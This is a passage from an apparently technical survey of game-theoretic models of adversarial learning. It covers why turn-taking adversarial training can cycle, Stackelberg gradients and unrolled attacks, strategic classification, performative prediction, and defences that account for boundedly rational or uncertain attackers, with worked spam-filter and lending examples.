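For images, Meunier's theorem suggests a way to test how much randomising could help. A researcher could fix a distribution of attacked images in advance and train new networks on it. The lowest error that any network of that kind can reach on those images is a lower bound on the risk of every mixture of such networks. The risk of the best single network is an upper bound on the risk of the best mixture. Randomising could reduce the risk by at most the gap between the two bounds. In practice both bounds would be estimates,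 because neither training nor attacks are perfect.

If the numbers remained far apart, the next step would be to compare a mixture with a single network trained on the same budget, and with a deterministic vote among the mixture's members. The attacks should target each member separately as well as the average, since the simple attack on Pinot's first network would have exposed the flaw in the 55% figure.

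For spam and fraud, whether moving first matters and randomising helps depends more on the attackers than on the networks. A mail provider could commit to a randomised filter on some of its domains, publish the probabilities, and see whether spammers disguise less of the mail they send there. It would also need to know what each attempt costs the spammers and how many times they can try.

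## Computing the defence: retraining on attacks or anticipating them

The obvious way to compute a defence is to retrain repeatedly on attacks. The learner finds the best attack on its current model, fits a new model to the attacked data, and repeats. A mail provider that refits its filter to last month's spam does much the same thing. The process may never converge, but if it does, each side is playing a best response to the other. The result is a Nash equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game the learner's model is a minimax defence. Alternatively, the learner can work out how the attack will change as the model changes, and minimise its loss with that reaction included.

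### A weight that keeps changing sign

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training in which the learner and attacker take turns can fail even for a linear classifier in a zero-sum game. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The learner chooses weights $w$ to minimise the expected hinge loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, and the attacker shifts each feature by up to ε to maximise the same quantity. Given the label, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then move its mean to zero or past it.

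The attacker's best shift to feature $i$ is $-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$, as in the earlier linear game. Suppose the current model gives a non-robust feature a positive weight. The attack lowers the average of the feature times the label from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i-\varepsilon$, which is zero or negative. When the learner refits on the attacked data, the new weight is zero or negative, because replacing a positive weight with zero would lower the penalty without raising the expected loss. If the new weight is negative, the attacker shifts the feature the other way, the average becomes $\mu_i+\varepsilon$, and the next refit makes the weight zero or positive.

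This happens with the two features from the earlier minimax example (averages of 1 and 0.2, ε = 0.3) if they don't vary within a class and the penalty is small.

| Model | Weights | Margin, no attack | Margin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to unaltered data | (0.96, 0.19) | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| First refit | (1.40, −0.20) | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Second refit | (0.95, 0.68) | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| Third refit | (1.40, −0.20) | 1.36 | 0.88 |
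| Nash equilibrium | (1.43, 0) | 1.43 | 1.00 |

After the first refit, the learner alternates between two models forever, and both have a smaller attacked margin than the equilibrium model. The model from the second refit is even worse than the one that ignored the attacker.

With two features, the cycle only costs the learner some margin. The general theorem concerns data with many weak features. One feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Each of the others has a positive average $\mu_j$ below ε/2 and a bounded variance. The weights never converge if there are enough weak features and λ is large enough. In the simplified version of the theorem, it is sufficient that

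$$p<1-\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma}{\|\mu'\|}+\frac{\lambda}{2\|\mu'\|^2}\right)-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\lambda}},$$

where $\mu'$ is the vector of the weak features' averages and σ, which must be at least 1, is an upper limit on their standard deviations.

Adding weak features makes $\|\mu'\|$ larger and the bracket smaller, but doesn't change the last term. With $p=0.7$ and $\sigma=1$, λ has to exceed about 5.6 however many weak features there are, which is a heavy penalty. Under these conditions, each refit puts a substantial share of its weight on the weak features, because together they predict the label better than the strong feature does alone. Those weights can't keep their signs, so each one changes by at least its own size at every round. The weights could then settle only at zero, which Balcan and colleagues rule out by showing that the best model for the attacked data always has some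 minimum size.

### The equilibrium that taking turns misses

Balcan and colleagues directly construct a Nash equilibrium of the same game. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full ε but each non-robust feature by only $\mu_i$, which makes the non-robust feature's average exactly zero. That feature is then useless, so the learner gives it no weight, and the attacker gains nothing by shifting it differently. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features.

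Pinot and colleagues prove that their game has no equilibrium in deterministic moves, but the proof does not apply here because this attacker is not penalised for its changes.

An attacker that plays its best response has no reason to pick the equilibrium shift. The full ε does more damage when the weight is positive, and every shift is equally good when the weight is zero. The learner can avoid this problem by substituting the attacker's best response into its own objective before minimising. The attack then becomes a term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in the loss, as in the earlier minimax problem for linear classifiers, and the learner accounts for the attack reversing direction if a weight changes sign. Balcan and colleagues prove that the solution gives no weight to non-robust features.

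They compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and a strong feature that was right 70% of the time. The model trained by taking turns classified every unaltered input correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. The model trained with the substitution scored 70% on both measures, the most the strong feature can achieve alone. The penalty was λ = 0.01, far too small for the theorem to apply, so turn-taking can evidently fail in cases the proof doesn't cover.

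They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with changes of up to 64/255 allowed to each pixel. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with the substitution and 20% without it. With a limit of 96/255, it was about 50% with the substitution and zero without it, and at 128/255 both methods failed completely.

### One small step or a complete refit

Adversarial training succeeds on neural networks, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. The two cases differ in how far the learner moves before the attacker responds. The learner in the theorem finds the best model for the current attack, whereas in the procedure of Mądry and colleagues it takes one gradient step and then computes a new attack.

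For a linear classifier, one step is enough to remove the difference between the two methods. If the hinge loss on an example is positive and the attack stays fixed, the gradient of that loss is

$$-y(x+\delta)=-yx+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w),$$

which is also the gradient of the substituted loss wherever no weight is zero. A learner that recomputes the attack after every step is therefore minimising the right objective. In the two-feature example, while the loss is positive, each step lowers a positive second weight by 0.1 times the step size. Once the weight goes below zero, the attack reverses, and the next step raises the weight by 0.5 times the step size. The weight ends up hovering around zero at a distance of no more than half a step, and it converges if the steps shrink.

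The experiment on handwritten digits supports this explanation. Balcan and colleagues normally took five gradient steps per attack. When they took only one, both methods had similar robust accuracy. Compared with one step, two steps cut the accuracy of turn-taking by about 10 points and three cut it by almost 20. The substitution method improved slightly with more steps.

The non-convergence theorem therefore describes ordinary adversarial training poorly, but it points to a real risk for a provider that collects attacks for a month and then trains a new filter on them from scratch. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of exact best responses may not hold in practice. Training in small steps has no general convergence guarantee for neural networks either.

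### The leader's gradient

To see when small steps on the current attack are enough, suppose the learner has parameters θ, the attack is a vector $a$, and the players' costs are $C_L(\theta,a)$ and $C_A(\theta,a)$. Let $a^*(\theta)$ be the attacker's best response, and suppose that it is unique and changes smoothly with θ. By the chain rule, the learner's cost after the attacker has responded changes at the rate

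$$\frac{d}{d\theta}C_L\big(\theta,a^*(\theta)\big)=\nabla_\theta C_L+\left(\frac{da^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_a C_L.$$

Retraining on fixed attacks uses only the first term. The second is the effect of the follower's reaction. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, compute it from the attacker's own optimality condition. If the best response lies strictly inside the attacker's set of moves, then $\nabla_a C_A=0$ there for every θ. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

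$$\nabla^2_{a\theta}C_A+\nabla^2_{aa}C_A\,\frac{da^*}{d\theta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{da^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{aa}C_A\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{a\theta}C_A,$$

provided the inverse exists. (This is the earlier poisoning formula with the players' roles exchanged.)

In a zero-sum game $C_A=-C_L$, so the attacker's condition $\nabla_a C_A=0$ means that $\nabla_a C_L=0$, and the reaction term vanishes. A small change in the attack doesn't change the loss to first order. Danskin's theorem extends this to attacks at the edge of a fixed budget. The gradient $\nabla_a C_L$ need not be zero there, but the best attack can only move along the edge, which doesn't change the loss to first order either. If several attacks are equally good, the worst-case loss changes in any given direction at the highest of their rates. The learner in a zero-sum game can therefore ignore the attacker's reaction,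 as long as it keeps recomputing the best attack.

The term also vanishes if the payoffs differ from zero-sum only by a cost that depends on the model, like the cost of false alarms. It generally remains if the attacker pays for its changes, because $\nabla_a C_L$ then equals the marginal cost of the attack instead of zero. In the earlier case of a spammer who lowers a feature from 2 to $2-w$, the direct term for the spam score is $2-w$ and the reaction term is $-w$, which outweighs it once $w$ is above 1. (BETA training leaves the term out even though its players have different losses.)

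A test problem from Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, shows how badly this can go wrong. In its one-dimensional form, the defender chooses a number α and the attacker a number β, with payoffs

$$u_D=-7\alpha-\beta^2,\qquad u_A=-3(\beta-\alpha)^2.$$

The attacker copies the defender, so β = α. The direct term of the defender's gradient is always −7, so a defender that follows only this term lowers α forever. Adding the reaction term, −2α, gives a gradient of −7 − 2α, which is zero at the best commitment, α = −3.5, where the defender's payoff is 12.25.

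### Differentiating through the attack

The formula for $da^*/d\theta$ contains the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for each number the attacker can change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such numbers, so the matrix has about 9.4 million entries per image. A learner can avoid storing the matrix by solving the corresponding linear system iteratively. It also needs an attack that is very close to optimal, because the formula assumes that the attacker's gradient is zero.

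Fiez and colleagues keep the attack close to optimal by giving the attacker a much higher learning rate than the learner. In zero-sum games, they prove that this process can settle only at a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where no small change to the model helps the learner once the attacker has responded. Simultaneous gradient steps can settle at points that are neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria. The reaction term helps because it vanishes only when the attack is optimal. Near an equilibrium, it cancels the effect small attack errors would have on the learner's update. In other games the guarantee is weaker, and the process may reach an equilibrium only if it starts close to one.

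Another approach, called unrolling, replaces the best response with the output of a fixed number of gradient steps and differentiates through those steps. This avoids any inversion, but the learner then prepares for an attacker that stops early. In the test problem, suppose the attacker starts at β = 0 and uses a step size of 0.1, as in Naveiro and Ríos Insua's experiment. After $K$ steps it reaches $\beta=(1-0.4^K)\,\alpha$. For each $K$, the table shows the best defence against an attacker that stops after $K$ steps, and that defence's payoff against an attacker that reaches its best response.

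| Attack steps unrolled | Defender's choice of α | Payoff against the full response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | – |
| 1 | −9.72 | −26.47 |
| 2 | −4.96 | 10.12 |
| 3 | −4.00 | 12.00 |
| 5 | −3.57 | 12.24 |
| Full response | −3.50 | 12.25 |

A defender that anticipates only one step of the attacker's response is taking the right approach but gets a very poor answer. Anticipating five steps works almost as well as anticipating the full response, though a less well-behaved attack could require many more.

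Naveiro and Ríos Insua compare two ways of differentiating through $T$ attack steps. The backward method runs the whole attack, saving every intermediate version, then works back from the last step to the first. The forward method updates the derivative $da/d\theta$ alongside the attack, so it can discard each version once it has computed the next. Let $m$ be the number of values the attacker controls and τ the time needed to evaluate the payoffs once.

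| Method | Time | Main memory use |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | proportional to $T\tau$ | all $T$ versions of the attack |
| Forward | proportional to $mT\tau$ | current attack and its derivative |

In their timing test, the forward method's running time rose linearly with the problem's dimension, while the backward method's hardly changed. They recommend the forward method when memory is limited and the defender has few parameters. Their memory count leaves out the derivative, which has one entry for each pairing of an attack value with a model parameter. For a network with a million weights and one CIFAR-10 image, the derivative has about 3 billion entries, while the backward method would store about 123,000 numbers for a 40-step attack. The forward method uses less memory only if the model has fewer parameters than the attack has steps, which rules out neural networks.

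### Unrolling a short attack on text

Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, apply unrolling to language models. They represent each word as a vector and let the attacker perturb the vectors slightly. Their method, SALT, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the model's predictions with and without the perturbation. The attacker takes $K$ gradient steps to increase this penalty (one or two were enough), and the learner differentiates through them. Each step adds a product of a second-derivative matrix and a vector, which takes about two extra backward passes through the network to compute.

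The aim was better accuracy on ordinary text, with robustness as a side benefit. The translation scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and Adversarial NLI is a reasoning test with human-written examples that fooled earlier models. SMART is an existing method that uses the same kind of penalty without the reaction term.

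| Test | No adversary | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German to English | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| GLUE average | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial NLI (development set) | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

A Stackelberg game can also be zero-sum, since the first term describes the order of play and the second the payoffs. Zuo and colleagues contrast the two, but their attacker maximises exactly the penalty that the learner minimises, and the rest of the learner's loss doesn't depend on the attack, so the players are still fully opposed. With an exact attack, the reaction term would vanish by Danskin's theorem, and the learner would follow the same gradient with or without unrolling. The term matters in SALT because the attacker stops after a step or two. The gains are therefore evidence for accounting for an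 unfinished attack, but provide little evidence about whether the adversary should have different payoffs.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example of the same effect. One player chooses $x$ to raise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to lower it. Both start at 0.5 and take gradient steps of size 0.1. If they move simultaneously, they spiral away from the equilibrium at zero, and their distance from it grows from 0.71 to 0.91 in 50 steps. If the first player anticipates one step of the second player's reaction, the distance falls to 0.50. The game is zero-sum, but the second player never reaches a best response, so Danskin's theorem does not apply.

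### People who change their features to be accepted

Applicants to a lender or a university want a particular decision and have no interest in harming the model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the learner publishes a classifier and each person then changes their features if being accepted is worth more than the change costs. The learner wants its decision on the altered features to match the correct label for the person's original features. For "separable" costs, which depend on the gap between a score of the new features and a score of the old ones, the paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding a nearly optimal classifier. For arbitrary costs, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard.

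Suppose applicants' true credit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with at least 0.5 will repay. Being accepted is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising the score costs 5 per unit without making repayment more likely. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 0.2 if that gets them accepted. A lender that knows this sets the threshold at 0.7. Everyone with a true score of at least 0.5 is then accepted and nobody else is, so the lender makes no errors.

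A lender that retrains instead may start with a threshold of 0.5. Applicants with true scores between 0.3 and 0.5 raise their scores to exactly 0.5, and the lender wrongly accepts 20% of all applicants. In the new data, almost everyone at exactly 0.5 fails to repay, so if the lender sets thresholds in steps of 0.01, its best choice is 0.51. Applicants then raise their scores to 0.51, and the lender raises the threshold again.

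This stops at 0.60. The group at exactly 0.60 now makes up 20% of all applicants, and half of the group will repay. Raising the threshold to 0.61 would reject the whole group, plus another 1% of applicants who have honest scores just above 0.60 and will repay. On the current data, that would raise the error from 10% to 11%, so a lender that changes its threshold only for a clear improvement keeps it at 0.60.

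The lender doesn't see that most of the good applicants it would reject at 0.61 would raise their scores a little more and be accepted anyway. Every threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 is stable in this sense, including the best one, but a lender that starts low stops at the worst of them. Even at the best threshold, a fifth of applicants deserve to be accepted but still have to raise their scores, spending on average half of what acceptance is worth.

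### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study retraining whenever a model changes the data it will later face, whether or not an adversary is responsible. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data after the learner deploys model θ. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces:

$$\theta_S\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

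A performatively optimal model takes the change in the data into account:

$$\theta_O\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

If people respond optimally to each model, the stable model is the learner's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, and the optimal model is the best strategy for the learner to commit to.

The convergence condition depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $s$ limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. (The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other.) The smoothness $b$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data and the model. The curvature $c$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges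 to a unique stable model if

$$s<\frac{c}{b}.$$

If two models differ by a distance $r$, their data differ by at most $sr$, and the gradients on those data by at most $bsr$. Because the loss has a curvature of at least $c$, the models fitted to the two datasets differ by at most $(bs/c)\,r$. When $bs/c$ is below 1, every refit brings the learner closer to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues also show that refitting can fail to converge when this condition does not hold.

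In Balcan's game the condition fails because the sensitivity is unlimited. A tiny change in a weight, from just above zero to just below it, makes the attacker move the feature by 2ε. In the earlier example of the insurer that kept refitting to a customer's reports, the condition fails because a report close to zero makes the squared error almost flat in the weight, which leaves too little curvature. The lender's count of errors is neither smooth nor curved, so the theorem does not apply to it.

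Even when retraining converges, it may not reach the best commitment. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the data, every stable model is within $2Ls/c$ of every optimal one. Retraining is therefore a reasonable shortcut when people respond only weakly to the model. Spammers respond strongly, so for them the bound is likely to be too loose to help.

### The faster player follows

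The models so far assume that people respond fully to each of the learner's updates before it makes another. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides learn over time and shows that their relative speed determines the order of play. If people adapt much faster than the learner updates, the learner is in effect the leader. If the learner updates much faster, people lead, because they see its response to whatever they do. A learner that controls how often it updates can therefore choose which of the two Stackelberg equilibria the process approaches.

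Garrido-Merchán similarly points out that adversarial training is a Stackelberg game if the adversary trains to convergence between the learner's updates, and a simultaneous game if both update at the same rate.

To be a good leader, a learner that updates slowly must also judge each model by how it performs after people have adapted. The lender in the example waits for every applicant to respond but still ends up at 0.60, because it chooses each new threshold using data from the old one. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that avoids this mistake. The leader changes its strategy slightly at random, keeps it fixed until the follower has had time to adapt, and only then measures its own payoff. Over repeated trials, it learns which changes raise that payoff without knowing the follower's payoff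 or computing the follower's reaction. Loftin and colleagues prove that this approaches a local Stackelberg equilibrium under the same conditions as the method of Fiez and colleagues, if the follower adapts fast enough. They designed it for agents that have reason to cooperate, and a provider that tried it on spammers would get weeks of bad results from each unsuccessful trial.

Zrnic and colleagues also find that both sides can be better off when the learner follows. The insurer is a simple case. If it refits after every report and the customer plans for this, the customer gains nothing by misreporting, because the insurer always ends up predicting the true cost, so the customer reports honestly. The insurer's squared error is zero, compared with 0.0625 under its best commitment, and the customer's total cost falls from 1.125 to 1. Refitting diverged in the earlier version because the customer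 treated each new weight as final.

In the filter game, the provider does better by leading, so it should change its filter rarely and let spammers learn what gets through.

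## What the learner must know about its adversary

Letting spammers learn what gets through helps the filter only if they prefer to send plain mail when the filter is tolerant, find out that it is tolerant, and act on that knowledge. A learner that does not play a minimax strategy therefore relies on assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and rationality.

### A range of possible goals

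*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) models a learner that is unsure of the adversary's goal but has a prior, a probability distribution over the goal's parameters. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) extends the model from squared error to other smooth, convex losses.

In the squared-error version, the adversary has the same goal as in the earlier least-squares game, and a private weight $c_i$ measures how much it cares about the prediction for example $i$. Its best response $\dot x_i(w,c)$ is also the same, with the cost of manipulation γ equal to $1/c_i$. Because the learner doesn't know $c$, it averages its loss over the prior:

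$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_i c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(w\cdot\dot x_i(w,c),\,y_i\big)\Big]+\Omega_L(w).$$

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example thinks some customers will understate their risk, with γ = 2.25, and the rest will be honest. The last column of the table shows the insurer's squared error against an antagonist who can shift the report by 0.5 in either direction.

| Customers who misreport | Best weight | Average squared error | Error against antagonist |
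|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.06 | 0.045 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 0.068 | 0.77 |
| All | 1.5 | 0.063 | 1.56 |

The insurer's best weight depends on its prior and lies between the minimax weight of 1 and the full-information commitment of 1.5. Even if only one customer in ten is honest, the best weight falls halfway from 1.5 to 1.

Guo and colleagues present the averaged problem as a way to compute a Bayesian equilibrium, in which the players move simultaneously and the learner takes the adversary's plan as fixed. But in the formula above, the adversary's response changes with $w$, so the solution is the best commitment for a learner that moves first, which can differ from the equilibrium. With half the customers honest, the simultaneous equilibrium has a weight of 1.17 and an average squared error of 0.052, which is worse than the 0.047 from ignoring misreporting.

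They tested the averaged problem on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. It had lower error than both ordinary regularised regression and a Nash model that replaced the prior with its mean. Those two did fairly well when the prior had low variance and badly when it had high variance. However, the test drew the adversary's weights from the same prior the learner had used, so the results show only how well the method works when the prior is correct.

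### Forecasting the attack

In a Bayesian equilibrium, the adversary also has to work out which model the learner will choose, so it needs to know the learner's prior. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, reject such common-knowledge assumptions for security problems, because adversaries try to hide information. They use adversarial risk analysis, an approach that Ríos Insua, Rios and Banks introduced in 2009. The learner treats the contest as its own decision problem and forecasts the attack as follows:

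1. Write down the attacker's options, payoffs and beliefs about the defence.
2. Put a probability distribution on every payoff and belief that the learner is unsure about.
3. Draw a value from each distribution and work out the attacker's best move. Repeat this many times.
4. Use the frequencies of the moves as a forecast, and choose the defence with the highest expected payoff.

For a spam filter, let $\pi(x'\mid x)$ be the forecast probability that a spammer turns message $x$ into $x'$. The learner then estimates

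$$P(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_x \pi(x'\mid x)\,P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

The adjusted filter of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which the learner is certain of every disguise, and that certainty made it pass undisguised spam. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and a message makes up 2% of spam before any disguise and 0.1% of legitimate mail. If the learner is certain that spammers will disguise the message, it treats any copy that arrives as legitimate. If it allows a 10% chance that they will send it unchanged, it expects the message to make up 0.2% of spam. A copy is then twice as likely to be spam as legitimate, so the filter can block it.

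The learner can also forecast the response to each possible commitment. In the filter game, suppose the provider is unsure how much the spammer gains from disguise and thinks every value within 0.5 of its estimate is equally likely. Its best commitment is then to run the aggressive filter on 25% of messages instead of 50%, for an expected payoff of 3.25. If the gain could be anywhere within 3 of the estimate, the forecast is too vague to be useful, and the provider does best to run the aggressive filter on every message, as a minimax learner would.

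### What the adversary can see

The standard model of mixed commitment assumes that the follower knows the leader's probabilities exactly but learns nothing about which move the leader draws. In *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) keep the first assumption but give the follower a noisy signal of the move. They prove that the leader's payoff is at most the Nash value, which it gets when the signal carries no information, and at least the value of the best pure commitment, which it gets when the signal is perfect.

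In the earlier three-point example, the learner chose between two classifiers by tossing a coin. Suppose the attacker has a test that identifies the chosen classifier with probability $r \ge 1/2$. The attacker then moves the −1 inputs in the correct direction with probability $r$, so the learner's risk is $(1+r)/2$. The risk rises from 0.75 when the test is useless to 0.9 at $r=0.8$ and 1 when the test is perfect.

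In a zero-sum game, the learner can't lose by keeping both its probabilities and the draw secret. In other games, hiding the probabilities can destroy the benefit of commitment, because spammers who still expect the aggressive filter will keep disguising their mail.

Test messages alone may not solve this problem. Suppose the provider privately picks one filter, and the spammer runs a test that identifies it correctly 99% of the time. If the spammer were certain that the provider had picked the tolerant filter, it would dismiss any contrary result as an error and send plain mail. The provider would then gain by secretly switching to the aggressive filter. So in the only equilibrium where the provider doesn't randomise, it picks the aggressive filter and the spammer disguises its mail, which gives the provider a payoff of 2.

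The provider also randomises in two other equilibria. It picks the aggressive filter 1% of the time in one, for a payoff of 2.99, and 99% of the time in the other, for a payoff of 2.01. The test is equally accurate in both, so the provider's payoff depends on what spammers expected before they ran it.

A provider therefore has to make its policy known and credible. But a detailed description of the policy may also help spammers find weaknesses that the model leaves out.

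### An adversary that makes mistakes

Even a spammer who knows the policy may not choose the best response. Quantal response is a common model of such mistakes, in which better moves are more likely but not certain. If move $j$ has an expected payoff of $U_j$, the adversary chooses it with probability

$$\sigma_j=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}.$$

The parameter λ measures how rational the adversary is. At λ = 0 the adversary chooses at random, and as λ grows its choices approach a best response. The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs, so a learner must rescale it before using it in another game.

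In the filter game, if the provider runs the aggressive filter on a share $p$ of messages, plain mail earns the spammer $1-2p$ more than disguised mail. The provider's expected payoff is therefore

$$1+p+\frac{2}{1+e^{-\lambda(1-2p)}}.$$

| λ | Best share for aggressive filter | Provider's payoff | Payoff from a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 6% | 2.77 | 2.50 |
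| 10 | 32% | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| No mistakes | Just under 50% | 3.50 | 1.50 to 3.50 |

A mildly rational spammer is worse for the provider than a random one, which often sends plain mail by accident, or a perfectly rational one, which responds to small incentives. With a 50% share, the spammer's two options are equally good, so a quantal spammer sends plain mail only half the time at every value of λ.

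### Decoys on a computer network

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for a network defender. The defender commits to a probability of placing a decoy on each machine, and the attacker sees those probabilities and picks a target. The payoffs are based on severity scores for eight real software vulnerabilities, in simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines.

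On the smaller network, the best defence against a known λ had a value of −47.34 at λ = 0.1, −51.19 at λ = 0.5 and −49.88 at λ = 2. This value approached the standard Stackelberg value of −48.94 as λ grew. The most damaging attacker was only moderately rational, as in the filter game.

The larger network contains several copies of the same systems, and the standard Stackelberg defence leaves the attacker indifferent among five machines. The defender's expected payoff of −76.92 assumes that the attacker will pick the one that is best for the defender. The table shows the actual payoffs of this defence and two alternatives on this network.

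| Defence | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Stackelberg | −77.41 | −77.45 | −77.45 |
| Designed for λ = 2 | −77.36 | −77.28 | −77.16 |
| Designed for the average over six values of λ | −77.37 | −77.30 | −77.06 |

Rahman and colleagues also designed defences for six values of λ and tested each against all six. Every defence beat the standard one in every test on this network, by 0.03 to 0.49. In their published grid, the labels for the assumed and true values appear to be swapped. As labelled, several defences do worse against the attacker they were designed for than defences designed for a different one, which should be impossible if each is optimal for its own attacker. Swapping the labels removes nearly all of these contradictions and largely matches the figures in the table above. On that reading, a defender facing an attacker with λ = 50 gains 0.49 over the standard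 defence by assuming the right value, but only 0.13 by assuming 0.5, a difference of 0.36.

These differences are all under 1% of the defender's payoff. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from separate tests with rescaled payoffs and are hard to reconcile with these small margins. The gain can be much larger when tied targets differ more in value to the defender. With an older version of the severity scores, the standard defence had an expected payoff of −63.1 on the larger network but received about −80.

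The defence designed for λ = 2 also did better than the standard one against most attackers that follow other rules. It did up to 1.08 better against attackers who, when targets are nearly tied, choose the one that hurts the defender most, and 0.12 to 0.24 worse against attackers who usually or always pick the single target that the standard model predicts. In this game, a rough allowance for the attacker's mistakes therefore seems to protect the defender from larger losses at the risk of small ones, although every test took the attacker's payoffs as known.

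### Learning from repeated attacks

A defender that faces many attacks can adjust its commitment as it goes. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a defender that doesn't know which types of attacker will appear, how many there will be, or how many targets each will strike. All of this can change from round to round in whatever way is worst for the defender, which sees only the combined result of the attacks after each round.

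Chen and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the payoff from the best single commitment in hindsight minus the payoff the defender actually got. Their algorithm keeps expected total regret over $T$ rounds below a constant times $\sqrt T$, so playing four times as many rounds halves the limit on average regret per round. An earlier algorithm for a simpler version of the problem had a bound that grew as $T^{2/3}$, which would lower the limit on the average by only 37% over the same increase in rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$ growth rate in general.

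The algorithm learns quickly because it expresses the payoff of every candidate defence in terms of a few basic ones. A single result then provides information about all the candidates, and the defender does not have to identify the attackers.

The guarantee is limited for a learner that knows little about its adversary, because the defender must already know the payoffs of every possible type of attacker and learns only which types appear. The guarantee also assumes that each attacker responds to the current defence without trying to influence later ones. A spammer who expects to face the same provider for years might keep disguising their mail, even when plain mail would do better today, to persuade the provider that a tolerant filter doesn't work.

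### An adversary that needs to be accepted

Sometimes the learner can shape the adversary's goals through the rules of the contest. In *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations*, Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues (2026) consider a data collector that pays two outside computers to do the same calculation, such as finding the gradient of a machine learning model. One is honest but slightly inaccurate, and an adversary controls the other. The collector doesn't know which is which. If the two answers are close enough, it accepts them and uses their average.

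The adversary wants the average to be wrong, but it gets paid and affects the result only if the collector accepts the answers, so both players want them accepted. The collector is the leader because it publishes its acceptance threshold in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect.

Suppose the honest error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the collector accepts answers that differ by at most 2. The collector always accepts if the adversary shifts its answer by 1, and accepts half the time if the shift is 2.

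| Adversary's shift | Chance of acceptance | Mean squared error if accepted | Payoff with no reward | Payoff with a reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.79 |

The adversary's payoff is the chance of acceptance times the sum of the reward and the error. It prefers the larger shift when there is no reward, but with a reward of 2 it prefers the smaller one, and the collector always gets a fairly accurate result.

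Akbari Nodehi and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. First, for each threshold, they find the largest error the adversary can cause at each chance of acceptance. This calculation requires only one assumption about the players' preferences, that the adversary prefers more error and a higher chance of acceptance. The collector then uses the adversary's payoffs to predict which combination it will choose, applying the pessimistic rule for ties, and sets the threshold accordingly.

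The collector still needs to know how the adversary weighs money against error. A saboteur who doesn't care about the reward could submit wild answers every time and stop the collector from getting any result. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the collector learns a good policy by trial and error without knowing the adversary's strategy.

### How sure the learner has to be

Suppose a non-zero-sum model improves the learner's payoff by $G$ if it is right about the adversary and lowers it by $H$ if it is wrong, both compared with minimax. The learner should use the model only if the probability that it is right exceeds

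$$\frac{H}{G+H}.$$

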